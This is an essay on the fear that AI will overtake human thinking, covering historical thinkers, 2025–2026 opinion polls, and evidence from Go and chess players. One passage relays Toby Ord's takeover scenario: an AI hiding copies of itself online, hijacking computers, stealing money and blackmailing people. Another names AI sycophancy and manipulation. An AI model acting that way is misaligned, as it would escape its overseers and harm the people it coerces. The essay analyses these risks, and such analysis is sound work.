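# Whether AI Could Overtake the Human Mind, and the Case for Controlling It Early

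## The fear of being overtaken mentally, and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that perform tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as writing, translating or diagnosing disease. A common fear is that AI will overtake the human mind. Those who hold this fear expect people to hand over more and more of their thinking to machines, get worse at thinking for themselves, and end up believing and choosing whatever the machines suggest. This would not require robots or a war. Some conclude that governments should restrict AI early, before people come to depend on it.

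When Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, interviewed users in December 2025, a lawyer in Israel who uses AI to save time reviewing contracts wondered whether the ability to read unaided was slipping away. "Thinking was the last frontier," the lawyer said. A software engineer in South Korea worried that humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself. 56% of the Americans Anthropic (2026) surveyed fear cognitive dependency, which means losing the ability to think for oneself by relying on AI.

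### Three meanings of "mentally overtake"

The engineer's worry is that AI thinks better than people do, as it has in board games for years. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice* in the magazine Nautilus. In 2017, the company DeepMind built a program that learned Go from scratch and within eight hours far surpassed every human player. That is a defeat of a kind, but it does not by itself make people worse players.

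The lawyer's worry is that AI makes people think worse. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI system. Offloading is often sensible, but an ability may weaken when a person stops exercising it. This can happen even if the machine is not superior to the human mind. A pocket calculator has no intellect, yet someone who does every sum on one may lose the ability to do arithmetic without it.

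AI could also determine what people think by shaping their beliefs and values. This could happen even to people who reason well, just as propaganda can win over clever people. AI could therefore overtake the mind in one of these three senses without doing so in the others. A brilliant system would outthink people but change little else if they consulted it rarely and critically, while a whole profession's daily reliance on a mediocre one might do a good deal of damage.

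People who have let AI do their thinking may see nothing to resist. Being overtaken in this way differs from a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people against their will, by force, sabotage or seizure of vital systems.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a takeover need not involve much physical force either. Ord thinks a machine could seize control without robots, and he blames Hollywood and the media for the major misconception that it would need them. Without robots it could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but he thinks those are exactly what seizing control takes. The most damaging people in history, such as Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, were not the strongest. They used words to convince millions of others to fight for them. Ord suggests that an AI system might do likewise by hiding copies of itself around the internet, hijacking millions of insecure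 computers, using them to steal money, and then paying, blackmailing or persuading people to act for it.

If Ord is right, a machine's lack of a body does not make people safe from it. But his examples do not show that words can work without any force. Stalin's words moved soldiers and policemen, who then used force on everyone the words had failed to win over. The fear of being overtaken mentally goes further than Ord, since it supposes that influence and dependence could be enough without force. This could happen even if the machine does not seek power, because millions of people could each give up a little of their judgement to a system with no aims of its own.

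### The fear from Plato to Wiener

People suspected that tools could weaken the mind long before computers existed. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who brings his inventions to King Thamus and recommends writing as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory and will read many things without instruction, so that they seem wise but remain mostly ignorant. He also warns that the inventor of an art is not the one to judge its harms, because his fondness for it biases his judgment. Socrates then adds that a written text cannot answer a question and only repeats itself. Thamus's complaint about memory and false wisdom still applies to a machine that can reply, though Socrates's does not.

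The *Phaedrus* is also a dialogue about rhetoric, and in it Plato comes close to the fear that someone else could decide what people think. Socrates says that an accomplished speaker has learned which kinds of speech persuade which kinds of people, can recognise each kind of person when he meets one, and chooses his words accordingly. Elsewhere he reports the view of the teachers of rhetoric that nobody in the law courts cares about truth, only about what convinces. A speaker with both this skill and this indifference to truth would be close to what people now fear from a persuasive machine.

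Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, imagined machines outgrowing their makers in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius." Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than plants or animals, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. People give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, he writes, and that ability will be to them what intellect has been to humans, until "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." The machines do not conquer people in his account, since they depend on people to build, feed and repair them, and he expects them to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs.

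The letter is partly a joke (Butler thinks courtship between machines is still some way off), but it ends with an uncompromising argument for early control. Butler calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, the objection proves that "the mischief is already done" and that people have not only lost their freedom but accepted the loss.

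E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is also about dependence on machines, but leaves out their evolution. People live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, medicine and a constant exchange of lectures. They prize second-hand or even tenth-hand ideas and avoid direct observation. The better a worker knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, until nobody understands the whole Machine and people serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When it starts to fail, the music groans and the bath water stinks, and people complain, then get used to it. The repair committee eventually admits that the mending apparatus itself needs mending, and the whole system soon collapses, killing its inhabitants. Forster's characters lose the ability to run their world, and most of their ability to notice the loss,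 though nothing conquers them.

By the middle of the century computers existed, and whether they could think had become a practical question. Alan Turing (1951), a mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, disputed the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you" in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme. He proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. A schoolmaster would press one key to signal pleasure and another for pain, and the machine would learn from a record of its past choices and their results. Turing thought that once this method got going, machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's later novel *Erewhon*.

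The argument depends heavily on that "therefore", but Turing doesn't explain how a machine gets from being cleverer than people to being in charge of them. He even expected intellectuals to stay busy trying to keep their own intelligence up to the machines' standard.

Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied part of the missing account in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore correct it whenever they like. Checkers programs of his day could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. Speed mattered more to Wiener. A machine that works faster than people can follow can escape their control even if it is no more intelligent than they are. They may eventually understand what it did, but by then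 their criticism is useless, like the reaction of a driver whose car has already hit the wall. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because they send back no information about the position of his body. Similarly, being able to switch a machine off does not help people who cannot tell when to do so.

Wiener also saw a contradiction in what people want from their machines. They want a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. He thought the clever Greek slave of a duller Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. The slave had no weapon or legal power, but presumably his master had found him right too often to overrule him.

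### What people stand to lose

The Roman master has lost some of his autonomy, that is, his ability to form his own judgements and act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, contains a more exact account. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish three parts:

- Authenticity: a person's values and motives are genuinely their own, and do not result from manipulation or deception.
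- Agency: the person has the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out their choices.
- Decision-making competence: the person can understand a situation, plan, and regulate their own conduct.

Competence supports the other two, because someone who cannot follow the reasons for a choice can hardly endorse it in an informed way, and someone who cannot plan will have trouble carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, which makes such autonomy hard to measure.

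Still, the division helps to show which part of autonomy is harmed. If AI merely thinks better than people do, their autonomy may be unaffected. If it makes them think worse, they lose competence, and if it decides what they think, they lose authenticity. A takeover harms agency first, because people could keep their judgement and values, as a prisoner can, but lack the freedom to act on them.

Much of the research on these harms concerns chatbots, which are programs that combine a language model with other software, such as a screen to type into and filters for harmful content, so that a user can hold a conversation. A language model is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text to produce, translate or summarise language. The most informative studies are often randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance, for instance to work with or without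 a chatbot. This helps them attribute a difference in results to the chatbot rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use one.

### The argument in six premises

People who share the fear often move straight from "AI is getting cleverer than us" to "we must control it now", much as Turing moved from outstripping to control. With the intermediate steps put in, the argument goes like this:

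1. AI exceeds human intellect, or will exceed it. The claim is about performance on mental work in general, beyond games or arithmetic. It leaves open whether machines are conscious.
2. People who rely on AI lose skill. The term for this is deskilling: losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool performs the task.
3. People accept AI's answers unchecked. Researchers speak of cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI system's answer as their own with little or no checking. Skilled people can do this too, out of haste or trust.
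4. AI can steer people's beliefs and values. It might do so by manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning where honest persuasion offers reasons and evidence. It might also do so by sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy. Nobody has to intend the result.
5. Together these things can end human control without force. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for a case in which over-reliance on AI undermines human control, and some researchers describe a broader process of gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step.
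6. The loss is hard to reverse, so control must come early, and it is worth the benefits forgone. Early control means limits on building or using AI that take effect before the feared harm is proven or widespread.

Loss of skill, unchecked acceptance and steering are separate routes to a loss of control, so one could turn out to be unimportant while the others remained. Superior intellect supports the argument by giving people a reason to rely on AI and trust it, but they might do both with a machine no cleverer than themselves. The last premise is the most demanding because it makes claims about reversibility, timing and the sacrifices involved, and the case for early control needs all three.

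Premises 1 to 5 are factual. Experiments, surveys and records of how people use AI can in principle settle the first four, although someone first has to decide what counts as intellect, and the line between persuasion and manipulation is partly a moral one. The fifth is a forecast about whole societies, and no randomised trial could test it directly.

The sixth openly involves values. How hard a loss would be to undo is a question of fact, but whether to give up better medicine or faster economic growth to avoid it is a question of values, as is how much risk justifies acting on incomplete evidence. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

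The argument also assumes that human control is worth having for its own sake, or at least worth more than comfort. Butler saw that this assumption was open to question. He granted that people would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild state, but he still called for war on the machines. Someone who cares only about human welfare could accept the first five premises, believe Butler that the machines would treat people kindly, and see no reason to stop them from taking control.

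## What the public fears and what it wants done

Butler preferred war on the machines to a comfortable life under them. Opinion polls give some idea of how many people would side with him today, and of how many fear that AI will weaken people's thinking. They cannot show whether that fear is correct, because they collect forecasts and do not test anyone's thinking.

### How common the fear is

The Anthropic Public Record, a survey YouGov carried out for Anthropic between 1 November and 11 December 2025, found that 56% of Americans fear cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think for themselves. The 51,993 respondents, aged 16 and over, read a list of 20 possible harms from AI, marked each one that concerned them personally, and then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64%, cognitive dependency second, and misinformation third at 52%. The Decoder's *Over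 half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that the least common fear on the list was a rogue AI destroying civilisation, at 27%, about half the share for cognitive dependency.

The 56% whom Anthropic counted as worried include everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or a stronger answer, so the share who worry a lot is presumably much smaller.

There is also reason to be careful with the survey as a whole, because a company that sells AI commissioned it and because people sign themselves up for YouGov's panel. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys of attitudes to AI and left out every poll that used an opt-in panel, because such panels can badly mislead. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, put the same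 question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. A huge sample does not prevent this problem. Anthropic's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not differences between people who join an online panel and people who don't.

A poll with a better sample had a similar result, though. In October 2026 the polling firm Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from a panel it recruits at random. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 62% saw a high risk that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI, just behind the loss of many jobs (65%) and well ahead of human extinction (33%). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saw a high risk to people's decisions. "High risk" is also a more demanding answer than "somewhat worried", so Anthropic's method does not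 seem to have created the fear.

In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected it to make them better, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. The split was 40% to 19% for making difficult decisions and 38% to 29% for solving problems. In the same survey, 51% were extremely or very concerned that using AI would make people less able to do things on their own, while 21% had the same level of concern that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use it.

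Experts are somewhat less pessimistic than the public. In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked American adults about human capacities in 2035, using questions it had asked experts six months earlier. The public was more negative than the experts about decision-making, problem-solving, creative thinking, curiosity and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). The two groups were about equally worried about people's capacity to think deeply about complex ideas and to act independently. The comparison is rough because AI and the news about it changed in those six months, and more of the public answered "not sure".

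In the same survey, Americans with more formal education were more likely to expect harm, which is the reverse of the usual pattern with new technology. This suggests that people don't fear AI simply because they know little about it. The largest group, 41%, expected the changes to human traits to be a fairly equal mixture of better and worse, while 25% expected them to be mostly for the worse and 9% mostly for the better.

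General unease about AI rose suddenly and then levelled off. In 2022, 38% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). That rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and was 52% again in June 2026. AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, so this concern seems to depend more on people noticing AI than on what AI can do. Concern has risen more recently on other questions. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier.

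### Why the people who rely on AI worry less

Anthropic also asked its respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency would feel significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. That works out to roughly 11% of all respondents who were reliant on AI and worried about dependency, and 15% who were reliant but not worried, so more than half of the reliant respondents did not worry about dependency.

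Anthropic concludes that people who fear cognitive dependency mostly haven't experienced it so far. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if people who feared dependency avoided AI for that reason and so had nothing to miss, or if people who used AI every day were reassured to find that they could still think. Among Americans who use AI daily at work, 46% worry about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never use it there, which fits either explanation.

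I would expect temperament to explain part of the difference.

About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. Nearly two-thirds of them said they try new technology early, compared with 30% of the general public. These heavy users worried less about every harm on the list, including terrorism. Using a chatbot is unlikely to teach anyone that terrorists will not misuse AI, so their lower concern probably reflects their general outlook more than anything they have learned about their own minds.

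Age complicates the idea that experience reassures people. Younger Americans use chatbots more than older ones, yet in Pew's 2025 survey 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. (Older people were more likely to say they were not sure, which accounts for some of the gap.)

A darker reading is that reliance itself dulls the worry. Forster's characters could no longer judge how much they had lost, and heavy users of AI might be in the same position. This could be true, but it is a risky argument, because if worry is evidence of harm and the absence of worry is evidence of worse harm, no survey result could count against the fear.

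The question about disruption also measures something milder than dependency. An accountant who lost spreadsheets tomorrow would find it very disruptive but could still reason about money. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using AI and test their abilities over time.

### Fear for others and fear for oneself

Some of the people most worried about dependency on AI may be worried on other people's behalf. According to The Decoder, this worry reaches 61% among people who work in education and in arts and design, and is lowest among construction workers, at 39%. In Anthropic's separate interviews with 81,000 Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than average to say they had seen cognitive atrophy firsthand, presumably in their students.

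People sound more positive about AI when they describe their own use of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 30% said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. When asked about how informed they are, 28% said chatbots help and 5% said they hurt. For creativity, the figures were 21% and 11%.

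Much of the gap between the 53% who expect AI to make people less creative and the 11% who say chatbots hurt their own creativity comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Half of the adults in the 2026 survey did not use chatbots and so could not report any effect. Among users, about 43% said chatbots help their creativity and 22%, not a trivial share, said chatbots hurt it. The 2026 survey also asked about people's own present use, while the other asked them to predict what AI would do to society.

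The comparison is fairer when a single poll asks people about both themselves and society. Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos did this in the surveys above, and Fox News did it with American voters in April 2026.

| Poll | Harm | To society or people in general | To oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Negative impact over the next 20 years | 40% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Fewer jobs / own job obsolete (workers only) | 70% | 30% |
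| Fox News, April 2026 | AI hurts people's daily lives / own life | 38% | 30% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | AI is a bad thing | 57% | 49% |

Where the two questions match closely, the gap is real but only 8 or 9 points, much smaller than the creativity figures suggest. None of these polls used the same wording to ask people about their own thinking and other people's, so the size of the gap for mental abilities is unknown.

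People can consistently expect AI to harm others but not themselves. A fall in the number of jobs would hurt only some workers, so someone can expect it and still feel safe. Similarly, if AI made a third of the population worse at thinking, the other two-thirds could truthfully say that people were getting worse at thinking but that they themselves were fine.

Alternatively, people may be misjudging themselves. Media researchers describe a "third-person effect", the tendency to believe that advertising or propaganda sways other people more than oneself. There is an extra reason to expect this with AI. A teacher can see that a student cannot explain the essay he handed in, but someone whose own AI-assisted reports keep coming out well sees no sign of a problem until the tool is gone.

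People's fear for others could also be mistaken. They know their own use of AI from experience and everyone else's mostly from the news, which has lately been alarming. If that fear is mistaken, the self-reports are the better evidence. Polls cannot settle which view is wrong, so measurements of skill matter more to the argument than surveys.

### Whether people think AI is cleverer than they are

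Twice a year since 2021, YouGov has polled about 1,000 American adults on the first premise of the argument, that AI exceeds human intellect or will exceed it. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists the three statements from which respondents choose the one they agree with most: most robots are already more intelligent than humans, robots will be able to become so in the future, or robots never will. They can also answer "none of these" or "don't know". In Britain, 50% expected robots to be able to surpass humans and 19% took the opposite view, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023). The word "robots" is unfortunate because it suggests a physical machine more readily than a chatbot.

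In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Respondents favoured AI for factual questions (44% to 18%) and complex reasoning (33% to 28%), but preferred people for creativity (37% to 25%).

People can think a machine is clever without trusting it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 21% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, though 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about. People's stated trust in AI may not match how they use its answers.

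### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup and Microsoft polled 37 countries in 2026, and in 34 more adults felt positive than negative about it (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Worry was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. As in America, frequent users trusted AI more and worried less, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the use or the attitudes came first.

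A poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First found a similar divide, GZERO Media (2026) reports. Views of AI's effect on society were most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes of economic growth and the pessimism partly to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs. Just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years.

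Many people are both hopeful and nervous about AI. In 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide thought AI products offer more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, so at least one in ten must have held both views.

These international polls measure general feelings about AI, so they do not show whether the fear that AI will harm people's thinking is mainly American. Anthropic's interviews suggest that it is not, since cognitive dependency was also among the top fears of the users interviewed, who came from around the world. But they all used one company's product. Comparing countries is also hard because a question that makes sense where most people use AI may confuse people where few do, as *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) explains.

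### What people want done

Most Americans think AI in the United States is developing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said the pace was too fast, 8% said it was too slow, and a quarter said it was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% against 54%). Eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with little difference between the parties.

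Butler would have welcomed the support of eight in ten respondents for human control, but it was easy to agree to because they did not have to give anything up. Similar shares of both parties also wanted the government to promote technological innovation. Respondents might also mean quite different things by control, from an off switch to a ban on chatbots in schools.

Anthropic asked people to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI serves humanity. Making AI companies legally liable for harm was chosen by 47%, putting safety before growth by 44%, and independent watchdogs with real power by 29%. Only 27% chose slowing development for safety, although most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

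Public support for liability complicates the case for early control, because companies pay damages after they have caused harm. The prospect of paying may make them careful beforehand, but liability works best for injuries that a court can identify. Someone whose judgement has weakened over ten years of using a chatbot would struggle to prove the loss, let alone its cause.

In Anthropic's survey, 71% of respondents and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. This result suits Anthropic, which has proposed mandatory safety testing by independent bodies, but polls by others have found similar views. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said the government is not doing enough to regulate AI. Support fell when the questions became more specific. Of the eight areas in Anthropic's survey, only privacy and child safety had majorities for more than a minimal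 government role.

People also doubt the institutions that would have to act. Only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 20% trust the federal government. Independent experts are the most trusted, at 43%. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so many Americans must want regulation while doubting that the government can do it well.

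The public's hopes for AI weigh against strict limits. When Anthropic asked respondents to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. These figures cannot be compared with those for fears, because people could mark as many fears as they liked. Hardly anyone hoped that AI would replace human contact; therapy and relief from loneliness ranked near the bottom of the list.

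Americans seem to want AI used for hard technical problems but not for matters of judgement. In Pew's 2025 survey, about two-thirds saw at least a small role for it in developing new medicines, while 60% wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted a human and an AI system together, 14% would choose the human alone, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone.

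## Being outperformed by AI and being diminished by it

In YouGov's July 2026 poll, Americans split almost evenly over whether AI thinks better or worse than the average person. Both answers are defensible, because AI can be better than people at one task, at most tasks or at nearly all of them. The argument's first premise is much easier to establish for one task than for nearly all.

A pocket calculator outperforms people at one task. Whether AI outperforms them at most tasks depends partly on how one counts tasks, since medicine could be one or a thousand. Nick Bostrom set the highest standard in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A system that was brilliant at proving theorems but could not identify which ones were worth proving would not meet that standard.

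### What AI can do in late 2026

AI has overtaken human experts fastest on well-defined tasks with checkable answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) traces several cases. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% on a test of graduate-level science questions and the best AI model scored 39%, but within about a year models had passed the experts. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, though they needed days of computing and human experts to translate the problems into formal notation. A year later, a DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the human time limit.

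AI has since moved from contest problems to research. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

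Lists of what only humans can do go out of date quickly. Margondai and colleagues count performance on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, among the more durable human advantages, because leading models scored under 5% in 2025 while people succeeded in 62% of their attempts. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

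Models now often, but not always, finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best-known measure of progress is the length of task that AI completes half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019. Margondai and colleagues report Ord's calculation that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are roughly a quarter as long. By that estimate, a system that completes eight-hour tasks half the time could reach 80% only on two-hour tasks, and an employer would need a success rate above 80% to leave it unsupervised.

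AI also does worse on tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research in a test called *TASTE*. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that newer models did no better than chance. With so few pairs, random guessing would often score five points above or below 50%, so the exact scores mean little. Still, a model that judged research as well as it solves puzzles would score well above chance.

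Forecasters expect this unevenness to last for some time. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a milestone fairly close to Bostrom's definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), assuming the milestone is reached this century. They answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, and might give earlier dates now. For now, the first premise is true of a large and growing number of tasks, but the claim that it will hold for nearly all tasks is still a forecast.

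### What happened to chess and Go players

If AI overtook the human mind tomorrow, that would not mean anyone's mind had got worse, because being outperformed is only a comparison. An accountant reasons as well as before on the day a better program comes out, though she may lose her job or her pride.

Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines for longer than almost anyone else. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, chess players' skill rose noticeably, especially among the young, and has kept rising since, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025). Ashe, a Go teacher, writes in *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* that human chess has flourished online, while the yearly computer championship never has more than a few hundred people watching at once.

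DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players of the board game Go, 4–1 in March 2016, and programs soon became much stronger than any human. Beheim notes that no human has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which converts a gap in rating into a chance of winning, whereas a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Being outmatched can be discouraging, and Lee gave AI's invincibility as a reason when he retired in 2019.

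Most professionals carried on, and by one measure they got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move he made and after the move the program would have made. A smaller gap meant a better decision. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made significantly better decisions and more often played novel moves, meaning ones that had not appeared in earlier games. The novel moves tended to go with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

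The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, though, and strong players memorise most of the opening. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, written by a tournament player, reports that the player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical game, and suggests that these matter less than later ones. On this view, professionals have memorised the programs' favourite openings but are no better at thinking. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways and rejected it, but the player finds none of their tests convincing. Ashe raises the same objection and says that play after move 60 has not improved at all.

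If the critics are right, the study does not show that AI makes people think better. But the argument for early control requires evidence that people have got worse, and "no improvement after move 60" is not a decline. Professionals seem to have been far weaker than AI for years without losing their ability to play.

A match in July 2026 also suggests that the best players are still formidable. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *World number one Korean player beats AI with two-stone handicap* (2026). He had five hours for the deciding game while KataGo had to reply within 20 seconds, and his head start gave him a 99% chance of winning in theory. Yet KataGo had soundly beaten other professionals given the same head start, and people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a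 success. Jang (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper Financial News that Lee now calls the difference between himself and Shin one of "heaven and earth".

### How learning from AI narrowed the game

Go players have gained better openings but lost some variety. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight moves that two players exchange in a corner of the board. For years the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of those played. After the first AI-powered Go program became publicly available in February 2017, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The most popular new pattern had almost never appeared before.

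The new patterns are better in that they leave the two sides more evenly placed. Players also spend less time on them and more on the later part of the game, which they cannot prepare with a program. That looks like sensible cognitive offloading. But players who once chose patterns to suit their own style now mostly choose the ones the program rates highest.

Beheim found a much smaller effect in 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. Variety had already reached its lowest point in 2012, when no program could beat a top professional, and Beheim links the longer decline to players merging into a few large communities. But he looked mainly at the first two moves, so both results can be right. Players can begin in the same places as before and still converge on the same eight-move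 exchanges.

Some people in the Go world worry that AI has taken away the game's creativity. Professionals now train every day by replicating the moves of the AI program KataGo, and Shin Jin-seo's moves match the program's more than 37% of the time, according to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Most of his moves still differ from the program's, either by choice or because he could not find its move.

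### When superiority could turn into harm

Professional Go protects its players from being diminished by AI in ways that ordinary life does not. They have to choose their own moves in tournaments, they learn from the results whether they played well, and they study the programs in order to play better without them. An office worker writing a report lacks these protections because the employer wants the report, nobody assesses the thinking behind it, and the program will still be available for the next one.

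Go players who lack this protection behave differently. In 2020, Ashe began teaching at an online school whose practice league had no ratings or prizes. By Ashe's estimate, about half the students used AI in at least one game, and one in ten used it habitually. Typically a student would get stuck on an awkward move and glance at the program already running on a second monitor. Others wanted to avoid looking incompetent. They felt they were still in control of their play and learning from it. Ashe thinks they were not learning, and compares them to mathematics students who memorise proofs and discover in the exam that they never understood them.

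This is one teacher's impression, and nobody compared the students' skill with that of a comparison group. But the students and the professionals both had access to programs far stronger than themselves, so the machines' superiority cannot by itself explain why one group kept thinking and the other often stopped. It matters more whether people have to make their own moves. Ashe found that camera checks stopped almost all cheating in important online tournaments, even though a determined cheat could easily have evaded them.

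AI that outperforms people is most likely to harm them where they can take its answer without doing the work themselves and notice no loss. This becomes more tempting as the AI improves, because working out one's own answer seems a waste of time.

The risk is greater when people cannot understand the answer. A Go program gives a move and a chance of winning but no reasons. Choi and colleagues found that the strongest tenth of professionals converged on the new patterns more than the weakest tenth did. In 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of the strongest group's play and 52.6% of the weakest group's. They infer that the best players can better work out why a move is good and how to follow it up. But players can adopt a pattern without understanding it, and the best may just memorise more diligently. If the inference is right, the people furthest behind the machine can learn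 the least from it and have the most reason to copy it. Chatbots do give reasons, which should help when the reasons are sound.

Convergence could also do more harm outside Go. If every player adopts a bad opening, someone will eventually find the refutation and win games with it. Views on economic policy or child-rearing can't be tested as clearly, so if millions of people took a mistaken one from the same system, it could go uncorrected for a long time.

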